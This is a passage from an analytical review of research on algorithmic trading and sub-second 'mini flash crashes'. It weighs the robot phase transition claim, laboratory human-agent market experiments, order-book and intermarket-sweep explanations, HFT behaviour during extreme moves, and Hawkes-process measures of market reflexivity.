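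More sophisticated agents can also crowd. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents built on small language models compete for a shared resource, such as charging points for electric cars. In each round, each agent either tried to use the resource or held back, and the resource was overloaded if more than C of them tried. When C was less than about half the number of agents, the more sophisticated populations typically overloaded the resource more often than the simplest one. When C was larger, the most sophisticated populations did best.

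The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Johnson set each agent in the simplest population to try with a probability of C/7, which makes demand exactly right on average. The more sophisticated agents had no such setting and never saw C. A more telling result is that, when the resource was scarce, the population that did worst was made up of identical models that learned from experience and could all end up making the same choice. Agents can evidently crowd because they share a model, however much each can remember. The game proceeds in rounds, so this result is about how similar the agents are, not how fast they act.

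### What "phase transition" means

In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change in a system's behaviour when some condition passes a critical value, such as water boiling at 100°C. Strictly, some measurable quantity must change sharply at that value, and the change is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system.

The basic minority game does have such a transition. In simulations, Challet and Marsili found a critical value of about 0.34 for 2^m/N, or an η of about 0.68. Above it, recent history helps predict which side will be in the minority, and some agents settle permanently on one strategy. Below it, history no longer helps and every agent keeps switching strategies. The game's predictability therefore changes sharply at the critical value. Hart and Johnson looked instead at the size of the swings, which the preprint relies on, and concluded that "phase transition" is "not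 strictly correct" because the swings never shrink to zero.

The term is looser still for real markets. Nobody has measured η, so nobody can say where a market stands relative to the critical value. Johnson and colleagues infer a transition from how the statistics of price moves change with their duration, but duration is a property of each event, not of the market as a whole. The same share can have a 200-millisecond event and a two-second event on the same afternoon. Calling these two phases means that the market's behaviour depends on the timescale being examined, whereas water at a given temperature and pressure is normally either liquid or steam.

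Turiel and Aste (2022), in *Heterogeneous Criticality in High Frequency Finance*, also report a phase transition in flash crashes, but it depends on the number of shares involved rather than on duration. They counted how many of 300 heavily traded Nasdaq shares had unusually large price jumps, up or down, in the same minute between January 2017 and September 2020. The transition came at about five shares. Smaller crashes mostly involved volatile shares that are harder to trade, while larger ones regularly involved very large companies such as Microsoft and Apple. Above the transition, much the same shares appeared regardless of how many jumped.

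Turiel and Aste found this pattern in data but didn't model how it arises. They suggest that high-frequency firms that trade shares in many companies may withdraw from all of them at once, removing liquidity across the market. But their data don't identify the traders, and news about the whole economy would also move the largest companies' share prices together. The prices were sampled once a minute, which leaves people time to react, so the result isn't evidence for or against a separate regime below one second.

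### When delay itself causes instability

Other models give timing a direct role. Clack, Court and Zaparanuks (2020), in *Dynamic Coupling and Market Instability*, model high-frequency market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell at the same time and try not to hold too many shares. Each firm's program uses the exchange's confirmations to work out how many shares the firm holds, then sends orders to correct any excess. In this model, unexpected delay can set off violent oscillations between firms, even when each firm's strategy looks stable on its own, and regardless of how complex the strategies are.

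The rules explain how late information might do this. Suppose a firm holds 100 shares too many and sells them, but the confirmation is late, so its program still counts 100 too many and sells another 100. When both confirmations arrive, the firm is 100 shares short and has to buy. If the buyer was another market maker with a similar limit, that firm now has too many shares and starts to sell. Clack and colleagues compare the result to the "hot potato" trading of the 2010 Flash Crash, when high-frequency firms rapidly passed large orders back and forth. That burst of activity also overloaded the exchanges' computers, which can cause more delay.

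Speed matters here in a way it doesn't in the crowding model. A delay of one millisecond makes almost no difference to a trader who acts once a second, but a program that acts every ten microseconds could send 100 orders based on old information in that time. The faster the traders are, the smaller the delay that can destabilise them. But the effect depends on how long the delay is relative to the traders' own pace, so slow traders could fall into the same oscillation if their messages were even slower. This mechanism therefore gives no reason to expect a change at human response time.

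Real prices offer some suggestive evidence of such effects. In his 2017 article on deliberate exchange delays, Johnson examined half a second of trading in Suncor shares, during which delayed trade reports arrived in three bunches. Each bunch came a few milliseconds before a marked change in the price: a change of slope, a large fluctuation and a collapse. Johnson's explanation is that programs relying on the slower reports responded to each bunch as if activity had suddenly risen. This is a single example, with no count of how often reports bunch together without a marked price change following. Johnson wrote that nobody yet understood how adding delays would affect the market as a whole.

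In theory, sudden crashes can also arise in a market where people still trade alongside machines. *Rock around the Clock* (2014) models a market in which slow traders act at set times and fast ones act whenever the price moves enough. Adding the fast traders made prices more volatile and produced flash crashes, because they left wide gaps between buying and selling prices and tended to sell at the same time. When they cancelled orders more often, crashes became more frequent but shorter. The fast traders also followed different strategies from the slow ones, so the crashes can't be attributed to speed alone.

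## Does the transition appear in laboratory markets?

In a laboratory market, researchers know who made every trade, which stock-market records don't show, and can set how fast the machines act. Cartlidge and Cliff (2012), in *Exploring the “robot phase transition” in experimental human-algorithmic markets*, used such a market to look for the change that Johnson and colleagues had inferred from share prices. They named it the robot phase transition, an abrupt change from a mixed phase, in which people and machines trade with one another, to an all-machine phase. The UK government's Foresight project commissioned the experiment, which took place in Bristol in March 2012, six weeks after Johnson and colleagues' preprint appeared.

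### The Bristol experiment

Twenty-four students took part, in four groups of six. In each run, three students could only buy and three could only sell, alongside three buying agents and three selling agents. Every few seconds, some of the traders received permits to trade one unit of an imaginary good. A buyer's permit set the highest price the buyer could pay, and a seller's permit set the lowest price the seller could accept. The difference between this limit and the trade price was the trader's profit, so a buyer with a limit of 230 who paid 210 made 20. Each student had a "shadow" agent that received the same permits at the same time, which gave people and agents equal opportunities.

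Each group played six ten-minute runs and changed seats between runs. The students earned £25 each, and the two with the highest profits won iPads. A software failure spoiled one of the 24 runs.

All the agents followed the same published strategy, Adaptive Aggressive, which estimates the market price from recent trades and adjusts how much profit to give up for a better chance of trading. Cartlidge and Cliff set the agents to wake and act every 0.1, 1, 5 or 10 seconds. Agents also woke whenever they received a permit or notice of a trade, so even a 10-second agent could sometimes act at once, and its latency could be much shorter than the time between its routine actions.

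The experiment tests only whether speed separates machines from people. It doesn't test Johnson and colleagues' explanation, that fast programs crowd into too few strategies, because the number of agents and their strategy stayed the same at every speed.

### Who traded with whom

Half the buyers and half the sellers were people. If every buyer is equally likely to trade with every seller, a quarter of trades will be between two people, a quarter between two agents, and half between a person and an agent. The share of same-type trades, meaning those between two people or two agents, should then be 50%. If people and agents separated completely, it would be 100%. Cartlidge and Cliff, in *Evidencing the “Robot Phase Transition” in Human-agent Experimental Financial Markets*, give the average for each speed:

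| Agents woke every | Usable runs | Same-type trades | Market efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 6 | 58.5% | 0.984 |
| 1 second | 5 | 54.2% | 0.984 |
| 5 seconds | 6 | 53.5% | 0.981 |
| 10 seconds | 6 | 47.5% | 0.983 |

With 0.1-second agents, the share was significantly above half (p < 0.0005). At the other speeds, it did not differ significantly from half. In *Modelling complex financial markets using real-time human-agent trading experiments*, Cartlidge and Cliff (2018) call this "tentative first evidence" of a transition, with a boundary somewhere between 100 milliseconds and one second. They add that the response to speed looked gradual rather than sudden.

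The averages fit a gradual change with speed much better than a boundary below one second. Slowing the agents tenfold, from 0.1 seconds to 1 second, lowered the share by 4.3 percentage points. Slowing them tenfold again, to 10 seconds, lowered it by another 6.7, so the larger drop came above the supposed boundary. The 1-second result also isn't good evidence of a fully mixed market, because five runs are too few to distinguish 54% from 50%. Even the p value for the fastest agents is probably too low, because the test treats the runs as independent, but each group of students played six of them.

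The fastest agents also did not produce anything close to an all-machine phase. About 41% of trades in those runs were still between a person and an agent, and people traded more with one another. The Government Office for Science's *Computer trading* (2012), the web page that introduces the study, nevertheless describes "a sudden change to a market in which humans cannot take part".

The timing of the permits could explain the separation without any change of regime. Every four seconds, one human buyer, one agent buyer, one human seller and one agent seller received permits at the same moment. To use a permit, a student had to double-click on it, enter a price and quantity in a pop-up window, and press a button, which must usually have taken several seconds. Two agents that could revise their offers ten times a second could trade with each other first, leaving the two students to trade together.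 A 10-second agent left its offer in the order book for longer, so a student had time to accept it. If separation depends in this way on how quickly agents act compared with the time people need to enter an order, it should keep changing even when agents act at intervals well above one second, and it did.

### How much depends on the agents' strategy

Cartlidge and Cliff had already run 24 experiments with another 24 students two weeks earlier, but discarded the results because of a fault in the agents. An agent accepted the other side's price immediately whenever the gap between the best buying and selling prices was less than 15% and its permit allowed the trade. The students learned to post prices that favoured them and wait. They earned 99.4% of their theoretical profit, while the agents earned 88.7%. Cartlidge and Cliff lowered the threshold to 1% for the later runs.

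These failed runs show that the main measure, the share of same-type trades, is sensitive to strategy. In more than 60% of their trades, an agent accepted a student's offer, so same-type trades made up less than 40%, compared with an average of about 53% in the later runs. Changing one number in the agents' strategy therefore seems to have moved the share by more than the 11-point difference between the fastest and slowest agents. The two sets of runs also had different students and partly different permit schedules, but a high share of same-type trades isn't a reliable sign of speed by itself.

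Cartlidge and Cliff acknowledge that their market could not produce crashes like those in the stock-market data, because traders could not switch between buying and selling and the experimenters controlled the flow of permits. They use the separation of traders as a stand-in for the transition. But traders can separate without prices crashing, so their separation isn't a sign of instability. In the 2012 runs, trades settled within about 1% of the theoretical market price whatever the agents' speed.

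### Did fast agents make the market less efficient?

A smaller series from 2011 seemed to show that faster agents reduce efficiency, which is the profit traders made as a fraction of what they would have made if every trade had been at the theoretical market price. The series had seven usable runs of 20 minutes each, three with 0.1-second agents and four with 10-second agents. Efficiency averaged 0.936 with fast agents and 0.960 with slow ones. The agents themselves did about equally well at both speeds (0.966 fast and 0.957 slow), but people's efficiency was 0.906 with fast agents and 0.963 with slow ones.

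The 2012 runs contradict this result. Market efficiency was between 0.981 and 0.984 at every speed, with no significant differences. The 2011 agents had the same 15% fault, which Cartlidge and Cliff found only while trying to understand the discarded runs. In their 2012 report, they advised readers to treat the 2011 conclusions with "extreme doubt" until someone replicated them independently. Those conclusions included the suggestion in *Studies of interactions between human traders and algorithmic trading systems* (De Luca, Szostek and colleagues, 2011) that algorithms had outperformed people in earlier research partly because that research had an artificial design. Once the fault was fixed, the agents outperformed people again.

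Cartlidge and Cliff were less cautious in 2018, when they listed lower efficiency among their main findings. They argued that the fault alone can't explain why only people suffered, and only when the agents were fast. They explained this by saying that fast agents traded mostly with one another, so one agent's bad trade was another's gain, while people had to trade at the resulting distorted prices. This is possible, but the chapter doesn't show that the 2011 agents traded mostly with one another, and there were only three fast runs.

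The 2013 version of Johnson and colleagues' paper, as quoted by Cartlidge and Cliff, cites the 2011 Bristol result as support and describes an efficient phase when machines act on human timescales and an inefficient one when they act within 100 milliseconds. That difference appears only in the runs with faulty agents.

A 2016 pilot study in Ningbo, China, which Cartlidge and Cliff describe only briefly, is another hint that speed can amplify bad strategies. Its agents used a different strategy, which allowed them to make offers at a loss. Prices settled near the theoretical level when the agents acted every 10 seconds, but not when they acted every 0.1 seconds. Cartlidge and Cliff think people can correct odd behaviour by slow agents but are overwhelmed by fast ones. An agent that acts a hundred times as often has far more influence on prices, but that influence should grow steadily with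 speed, so this explanation doesn't require a threshold at human response time.

### Later experiments

Nobody appears to have repeated the Bristol experiment exactly. The closest independent check is *Speed traps* (Peng, Shachat and colleagues, 2023), in which 746 students in Wuhan traded in laboratory markets. Some markets contained only people, and others also had fast agents, which became active about once a second, or slow agents, which did so about once every five seconds. In an example market with equal numbers of people and fast agents, each trading period began almost entirely with trades between agents, and people traded later. With slow agents, trades between people and agents were spread more evenly through each period. Peng and colleagues say this pattern fits the robot phase transition.

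But their fast agents acted only about once a second, and Cartlidge and Cliff found no significant separation at that speed. The result suggests that agents separate from people whenever they can complete a trade sooner, even if they act no faster than a person can respond to a simple cue. The fast and slow agents also differed in more than speed, because only the fast ones learned from rejected offers.

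Speed often cost these agents money. In markets where one or two fast agents sold to six people, the agents lowered their prices so quickly that they made very little profit, sometimes selling each unit for close to the least they could accept. Slow agents generally did as well as people or better. The strategy updates an agent's price after traders accept or reject bids and offers in the market, but only the fast agents reacted to rejections. That difference, as well as their speed, may have led them to lower their prices sooner.

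In two other experiments, a single very fast algorithm did not destabilise the market. In *Arbitrage bots in experimental asset markets*, Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat created two shares whose values always differed by a known amount, and added a robot that traded whenever the difference in their prices did not match that amount. A fast version acted at once, and a slow version waited until people had taken four more actions. The fast robot earned three times as much per period, 99 units of experimental money against 33, all of it at the expense of people. Yet both versions reduced the pricing errors between the shares by the same amount, a little under half. A third version, which also posted offers of its own, reduced them further despite a built-in delay, so the robot's strategy mattered more for prices than its speed.

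Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth (2023), in *Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare*, replaced one of eight traders with an algorithm that reacted instantly to news about a share's value. One version accepted other traders' out-of-date offers before those traders could cancel them, and another continually posted offers to buy and sell. With either version, prices were closer to the share's true value and less volatile than in markets with only people. People earned less when they faced the first version, much as slower firms lose money in real trading races. Neither experiment let fast algorithms react to one another, so the results are weak evidence about machine ecologies.

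Crashes did appear in an experiment that let many algorithms interact. In *Humans in charge of trading robots*, Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues gave students simple trading robots to use alongside trading by hand. Robots took part in two-thirds to four-fifths of trades. In early rounds, markets with robots had more frequent flash crashes and sudden price surges than markets without them. The University of Melbourne's *Human-robot interaction in financial markets*, a short summary of the research, makes the stronger claim that such events did not occur under manual trading. Price bubbles, in which a share trades well above its real value for longer than in a sudden surge, were no smaller or rarer with robots.

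It is hard to tell whether speed caused these crashes, because the experiment varied whether students could stop their robots, not how fast the robots acted. Asparouhova and colleagues had predicted early crashes for a reason other than speed. They thought traders would choose robots based on conflicting expectations about prices until the traders learned to coordinate. The comparison is also uneven, with 13 sessions that used robots and only four that did not. All four took place in 2017, while nine of the robot sessions took place in 2022 and 2023. To separate the effect of speed from that of interaction, an experiment would have to let many robots trade with one another and vary only their latency.

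## What causes sub-second price crashes?

The laboratory markets didn't reproduce the crashes in Nanex's catalogue, so evidence about their cause must come from records of real trading. Johnson and colleagues blame fast programs that crowd into the same strategy. Other researchers who examined similar events proposed simpler causes: a gap in American trading rules, single large orders, and order books with few waiting orders. Still others identify the trades of HFT firms to find out whether those firms absorb extreme price moves or make them worse.

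### A rule that protects only the best price

An American share trades on many exchanges, each with its own order book. Under the order protection rule, an exchange normally can't fill an order at a worse price than another exchange is displaying. But the rule covers only the best price on each exchange, so orders at the next-best prices are unprotected.

An intermarket sweep order (ISO) lets a trader use one exchange without waiting for it to check prices elsewhere. In return, the trader must at the same moment send further ISOs to the exchanges that are displaying better prices, for at least the number of shares displayed there. Suppose buyers are waiting on two exchanges:

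| Price | Shares wanted on exchange A | Shares wanted on exchange B |
|---|---|---|
| $100.00 | 100 | 200 |
| $99.99 | – | 2,000 |
| $99.80 | 100 | – |
| $99.50 | 200 | – |
| $99.10 | 300 | – |

A trader wants to sell 700 shares on exchange A at any price down to $99.10. To do so, the trader has to send exchange B an order for only 200 shares. Exchange A then fills the 700-share order from its own book, and its price falls by 0.9%, while buyers on exchange B are still offering $99.99 for 2,000 shares. A sweep like this would count as a mini flash crash if it went through enough separate prices.

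The main example in Golub and colleagues is a crash in Goldman Sachs shares on the New York Stock Exchange on 7 October 2008. In less than 400 milliseconds, 86,000 shares changed hands in 58 trades and the price fell by $1.89, or 1.6%. It then immediately returned to its earlier level. Every trade except the first was marked as an intermarket sweep order (ISO).

Golub and colleagues counted an event as started by an ISO if every trade in it was marked as an ISO, apart from any early trades at prices within the best quotes of the previous second. Of their 5,140 events, 3,488 (67.85%) met this test. They attributed another 238 (4.64%) to automatic routing. In automatic routing, an exchange that receives an ordinary order sends part of it to the exchange with the best price, then fills the rest from its own book once that price is gone. The remaining 1,414 events (27.51%) fitted neither description.

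During many of these crashes, other exchanges still had plenty of orders at better prices. This is evidence against the idea that crashes occur because buyers disappear from the whole market. Johnson and colleagues' model has a single price, so it can't represent a crash on one exchange.

The ISO marks are weaker evidence about what triggered the crashes. A fast trader who wants to trade at worse prices than other exchanges display generally has to use an ISO. If a dozen programs had started selling on one exchange at once, most of their trades would probably have carried the same mark. The marks also don't show how many orders were involved. The average event lasted 413 milliseconds, and an exchange's computers can normally process an order in a tiny fraction of that time. Many events may therefore contain several orders, although delays in reporting trades could also make a single sweep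 look longer than it was.

Mini flash crashes also occur without ISOs. Félez-Viñas found just over 3,000 of them in six months in Spanish and Italian shares, which the American rule doesn't cover (cited in Desagre, Laly and colleagues, 2019, *High-Frequency Traders and Flash Events*). Félez-Viñas also found that such events became rarer when trading was spread over more exchanges, according to Laly and Petitjean. Golub and colleagues, by contrast, blame this spreading for the American crashes. Both could be right, because extra exchanges may attract more buyers overall while the American rule lets a sweep bypass most of those buyers.

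The order protection rule took effect in 2007, and Nanex's catalogue begins in January 2006, so one could check whether events became more common once traders had a reason to use ISOs. The financial crisis began soon afterwards, which would make the comparison hard to interpret. Golub and colleagues studied only months in 2008 and 2010, after the rule took effect. They suggest that regulators consider banning ISOs but doubt that a rule protecting every price in every book would work, partly because traders could cancel the protected orders before anyone reached them.

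### One large order or many small ones?

Braun and colleagues looked for a way to distinguish one large order from a chain reaction. One large sell order makes buyers' highest offer drop in one big step, while many programs each selling a little in response to one another should lower it in many small steps. For each of their 5,529 events, they found the largest single step.

In 57% of crashes and 60% of spikes, the largest step was at least 0.5%. In 40% of crashes and 45% of spikes, it was large enough to meet the 0.8% threshold for an event on its own. (The preprint misprints this threshold as 8%. It also gives the average crash as 13.9%, which can't be right, since only 1.1% of crashes were larger than 5%.)

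Braun and colleagues conclude that most of the events were caused by large orders, which people as well as programs could have placed. If they are right about the large orders, most events can be explained without a crowd of algorithms. But the best bid can also drop in one step when a buyer cancels it and the next bid is much lower. If Braun and colleagues counted any such drops as the result of large orders, they overstated the role of large orders.

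This is difficult to check because their timestamps were accurate only to the second, and they spaced the trades evenly within each second. A busy second can contain dozens of trades and quote changes, so one can't reliably tell which trade caused which change, or whether any trade did. Several small orders that arrived almost together could also look like one large order.

Even on their reading, about 2,300 of the events had no single price step as large as 0.5%. Some of these may have been chain reactions, but others may have been medium-sized orders that arrived together by coincidence or in response to the same news.

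Golub and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They suspect that HFT firms sent the orders, because the events are so fast and because only brokers, and traders with special access through a broker, can send ISOs. Both clues are weak, since a person can also start a very fast crash with one order, and a broker can use ISOs to carry out an investor's instructions. Even if a program sent the order, one program selling a large block of shares isn't evidence that many programs were reacting to one another.

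In this analysis, a "large" order is one that moves the price a long way, even if it contains few shares. Goldman Sachs had 124 events in 2008, while Apple had nine. Braun and colleagues compared typical order books for the two companies and found many prices with no orders in Goldman's but very few in Apple's, so the same order would have moved Goldman's price much further.

### Thin order books

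Henrichs and colleagues argue that a shortage of waiting orders is the most important cause. In both 2014 and 2021, the spread (the gap between the best buying and selling prices) tended to widen shortly before an event. The spread widens when traders cancel the orders near the current price or other traders fill them. Most of the events occurred soon after the main session opened at 9:30 or after it closed at 16:00, when order books are filling up or emptying.

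Golub and colleagues found a different pattern in their four months of data. The average spread between the best prices on any exchange was stable at 0.24% in the minute before an event and rose to 0.58% in the minute after it. These figures make thin order books look more like a result of crashes than a cause. But Henrichs and colleagues followed the last 400 changes in the spread, which could take a few seconds or less in a busy share. A widening that brief would barely affect an average over a minute.

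Henrichs and colleagues attribute the largest cluster of events in their data to a short squeeze. The cluster occurred between 25 and 28 January 2021, mostly in American Airlines shares. Investors who bet against a share borrow it and sell it, hoping to buy it back later at a lower price. If the price rises instead, their losses grow and many have to buy, which pushes the price up further. That month, large numbers of small investors bought shares that professional funds had bet against, most famously those of the video-game retailer GameStop.

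Choices that people made over several days therefore seem to have created the conditions for hundreds of sub-second events, though programs may still have carried out most of the trades in them. The cluster also makes it risky to treat the rise from 526 events in 2014 to 1,461 in 2021 as an effect of growing automation. Without 28 January, the busiest day, the 2021 total would be 969.

Henrichs and colleagues also found that the events with the largest jumps in the best price tended to involve fewer shares. They take this as further evidence that thin order books matter more than big orders. But the way they counted shares would produce some of this pattern anyway. They counted shares traded from the start of the event until the price had moved by 0.8%, and a single large jump reaches that threshold almost at once, which ends the count early.

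A thin order book can't cause a crash by itself, because someone still has to trade. Henrichs and colleagues propose that traders cancel their orders, gaps open in the book, and a market order then moves the price across a gap. They say that any type of trader could cancel the orders or send the market order, and that interactions among algorithms don't appear to be responsible. Their data can't support the claim about algorithms, because they had trades and best prices but no record of who was trading, and they couldn't see orders further down the book.

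Machines may be responsible for the gaps. If many programs cancel their orders in response to the same warning sign, they can empty an order book before any sell order arrives. Golub and colleagues found possible evidence of this. In 37.99% of the events they studied, the best displayed price disappeared without anyone trading at it, apparently because its owner had cancelled before the public data feed could report the change. This was more common in shorter events with fewer trades and fewer shares. But the feed lagged behind the fastest traders, so some owners may have cancelled before the crash began and for unrelated reasons. The records also don't show whether the cancellations came from one firm or many.

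A mass withdrawal of orders would fit Johnson and colleagues' broader claim that crashes come from machines acting alike, but it would not confirm their model, which has no order book and so cannot represent cancelled orders.

### Do high-frequency firms absorb extreme moves?

Researchers whose data identify the trades of HFT firms usually work out whether these firms were net buyers or net sellers during a price move. A firm that buys while the price is falling absorbs some of the selling pressure, and one that sells adds to it.

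In *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018) found that high-frequency trading (HFT) firms on average absorb extreme price moves, and found little evidence that the firms cause them. Their data covered 40 large shares on the Nasdaq exchange in 2008 and 2009, and 26 firms that Nasdaq had identified as HFT firms. They divided the period into ten-second intervals and selected the 45,200 with the largest price moves, or one in a thousand. Sokolov, a co-author, reproduces the accepted text of the study in *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets* (2017).

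In an average price move, the HFT firms' incoming orders traded 2,296 shares in the direction of the move and their waiting orders traded 2,539 shares against it, so the firms absorbed a net 243 shares. They also traded slightly against the move's eventual direction in the ten seconds before it, which makes them less likely to have triggered it.

That average combines two opposite responses. When only one stock had an extreme move, HFT firms absorbed 1,296 shares. When two or more stocks had extreme moves within the same ten seconds, the firms added to the pressure by 549 shares in each stock. These joint moves made up 57% of all the extreme moves. Brogaard and colleagues think the firms' risk limits are responsible, since a firm buying ten falling stocks at once can lose far more than a firm buying one.

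These results are weak evidence about crashes that last less than a second. The average move was 0.48%, so many would have been too small to count as mini flash crashes even if they had been faster. Sokolov acknowledges that HFT firms might worsen the start of a move for a few milliseconds without this showing up in the data. The data also combine all 26 firms, so the total could have been close to zero even if half of them had sold heavily while the other half bought.

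Desagre and colleagues point out a more basic problem with ten-second windows, which can make a firm that worsened a crash appear to have absorbed it. Suppose a firm sells 1,000 shares during a half-second crash, then buys 1,200 over the next nine seconds as the price partly recovers. Over the whole window, the price has fallen and the firm has bought a net 200 shares, which hides its selling during the crash.

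Desagre and colleagues described the behaviour of HFT firms during crashes as virtuous in a July 2019 draft, but as ambiguous by December, after refining their methods. In moves selected over 1.5 seconds, the firms added to the pressure on prices. However, a statistical model that took other market conditions into account suggested that the firms reduced their aggressive trading in large companies' shares and increased it in small ones. The researchers also reported that HFT activity just before a crash was the best predictor of it. This could mean that the firms set off crashes, or just that they trade more when markets are already unstable.

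In the published version, *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events*, Desagre, Laly and Petitjean (2025) locate the start and end of each event from the sequence of price ticks instead of using fixed windows. They find no evidence that HFT firms trigger the events, but find that the firms make them worse by trading in the same direction. They warn that the choice of method is critical. Of these studies, this one comes closest to the timescale that Johnson and colleagues had in mind.

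Studies of slower crashes attribute them more directly to fast traders. *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes* (Bellia, Christensen and colleagues, 2020) examined 148 crashes in 37 large French shares in 2013. The average crash lasted 9.5 minutes and lowered the price by 1.35%. Investment banks' high-frequency desks, trading with the banks' own money, sold heavily at the start. The banks' market makers bought during crashes in single shares but sold when many shares crashed together. Slower traders did most of the buying in those joint crashes, largely through orders placed before the crash began.

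Bellia et al. and Brogaard et al. therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In both studies, some fast traders trade against a price move in one share but trade with it when several shares move together. The French evidence on joint crashes is limited, though, because all 27 happened on two days.

The two studies also define high-frequency traders differently. In the French data, banks' high-frequency desks accounted for 61% of trades, specialist HFT firms for 21% and slower traders for 18%. Nasdaq left the large banks off its list of 26 HFT firms because it couldn't separate their high-frequency trading from the rest of their business. Some of the "non-HFT" orders that HFT firms absorbed in the American study may therefore have come from other very fast programs.

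A research note from the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, covers sudden price moves in the shares of 350 large British companies between January 2014 and June 2015. "Hybrid" firms appeared to drive these moves. They mainly trade for clients but may use technology similar to that of HFT firms, so they don't fit a simple division between fast and slow traders. Barnes reports in *FCA says HFT firms exacerbate and profit from flash crashes* that HFT firms also made the crashes worse and profited from them.

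| Study | Length of the price moves | Who seems to start them | What HFT firms do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brogaard and colleagues | 10-second windows | Little sign that HFT firms do | Absorb moves in one share, worsen joint ones |
| Desagre and colleagues | Ultrafast, timed by ticks | No sign that HFT firms do | Worsen them |
| Bellia and colleagues | 9.5 minutes on average | Banks' high-frequency desks | Banks' market makers absorb some single-share crashes but worsen joint ones |
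| FCA | Up to 10 minutes | Hybrid firms | Worsen them |

Studies of slower crashes can't show what happens within a second. In a nine-minute crash, a person at a bank has time to notice the fall and tell a program to keep selling. The same firm may behave differently in a half-second crash, when its program can act only on rules that people have already written.

### Which records would settle the question?

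To choose between these explanations, researchers need records of every order, cancellation and trade on every exchange, timed by synchronised clocks accurate to microseconds and labelled with a code for each trader. The code should also link the pieces of an order that a program has split up. Otherwise, one investor's sale could look like a dozen traders selling together.

Such records would show a different pattern under each explanation. If a single order caused a crash, most of the fall would come from one trader's sales. In a chain reaction, several traders would sell one after another, each a few microseconds or milliseconds after the last trade or price change. If machines withdrew together, many traders would cancel their orders before most of the selling. These patterns could also combine. For example, one large sale could lead other programs to cancel their orders, which would make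 the next sale lower the price further.

The order of the steps matters because findings differ on when the largest price change occurs. Desagre and colleagues cite a 2011 analysis by Golub and Keane in which the first price change in a mini flash crash was always the largest, as one might expect if a large order started the crash. Henrichs and colleagues write that the largest jumps in the best price come after the event has started, which would leave time for other programs to react. The first result concerns trade prices and the second concerns quoted prices, so they don't directly contradict each other. Only a full record of a crash could show how the two patterns are related.

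Bellia and colleagues' French data include a record of each order from submission to trade or cancellation, with times in microseconds and the type of trader that sent it. Researchers could search the same data for crashes that last less than a second. But the data cover only one exchange, and the published analysis groups traders by type instead of following individual firms, so it can't distinguish several programs selling together from one program selling repeatedly.

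Researchers would also need to compare crashes with similar moments when no crash occurred, to learn which conditions make a crash more likely. Programs may often cancel orders together, and large orders may often reach thin order books, without the price moving by 0.8%. Even if many traders sold together during crashes, they might have been reacting separately to the same news. The crowding account would gain support if groups of programs repeatedly sold together when there was no news, and if crashes became rarer when the programs in the market were less alike.

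## Do machine-only interactions leave a distinct statistical signature?

Few market records identify who traded, so it would be useful to be able to recognise an all-machine system from the timing and size of its events alone. Johnson and colleagues assumed this was possible when they inferred the absence of people from a change in the statistics of price moves. If they are right, the same method could work for any machine ecology with a log of events.

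A pattern is a signature of machines only if it appears when machines act alone and is absent when people take part. The failed power-law fit below about one second is one candidate. Researchers have measured several other patterns, mostly for different purposes:

| Pattern | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Distribution of event sizes | Whether the largest events come from the same mechanism as the rest |
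| Clustering in time | Whether events come in bursts, and how long one event goes on influencing others |
| Share of self-triggered events | How much activity is a reaction to earlier activity |
| Shape of build-up and recovery | Whether an extreme event grew inside the system or came as a surprise from outside |

None of these patterns directly involves people or machines, so researchers could use one as a signature only after showing that it changes when machines replace people.

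### Events that trigger other events

A Hawkes process is a model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events. It was first used for earthquakes and their aftershocks. In market studies, an event is usually a change in the mid-price, the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices. The expected rate of events at time t is:

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

Here μ is the rate of events with outside causes, such as news. The sum adds the influence of every earlier event. Event i occurs at time tᵢ, and the "kernel" φ describes how its influence fades. The area under φ is the branching ratio, n, the average number of further events that each event directly triggers.

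If n is 0.3, an outside event triggers 0.3 events on average, those trigger 0.09 more, and so on. The average total, including the first event, is 1 + n + n² + …, or 1/(1 − n). This is about 1.4 when n is 0.3, 3.3 when n is 0.7, and 20 when n is 0.95. At n = 1, called criticality, the average total is infinite, and above 1 a single event can start an endless cascade. When n is below 1, it is also the share of all events that earlier events triggered.

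The branching ratio, n, has no unit of time. If every trader reacted a thousand times faster but otherwise behaved the same way, the kernel would become a thousand times narrower and a thousand times taller, and the area under it, which is n, would stay the same. In principle, n can therefore show whether automation changed how a market works or only sped it up.

### Did automation raise the branching ratio?

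Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, estimated n for the E-mini, a heavily traded futures contract on the S&P 500 index. They used about 24 million mid-price changes between 1998 and 2010, divided into windows of 10 to 30 minutes. Their estimate was about 0.3 until mid-2000, rose to 0.6 by late 2002 and was between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. They attribute this growth in short-term feedback largely to algorithmic and high-frequency trading.

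An increase in activity doesn't explain the result. Scattering each day's price changes at random, without changing their number, gave clearly lower estimates of the branching ratio, n. But the timing fits poorly with the paper's explanation, the growth of high-frequency trading (HFT). The branching ratio doubled between 2000 and 2002, when HFT made up less than 10% of share orders by the paper's own figures. HFT then grew by about 164% between 2005 and 2009, while n rose only slightly. Futures may have been automated earlier than shares, which would help explain the early jump in n, but the jump also coincided with the turmoil after the dotcom bubble burst.

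A high n also doesn't necessarily mean that traders are reacting to one another. If a program splits one investor's order into many small trades, the later price changes follow from the earlier ones even though only one person made a decision. Filimonov and Sornette list order splitting, along with herding, among the mechanisms that n captures.

Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, studied the same contract and found that n stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011. They used two-month periods and a power-law kernel, in which an event's influence fades slowly and can last for days. Filimonov and Sornette had used an exponential kernel, in which it fades much sooner. The main change Hardiman and colleagues found was in the shortest reaction time, the delay before one price change begins to trigger others. This fell exponentially, at a rate not far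 from that at which computer speeds improved.

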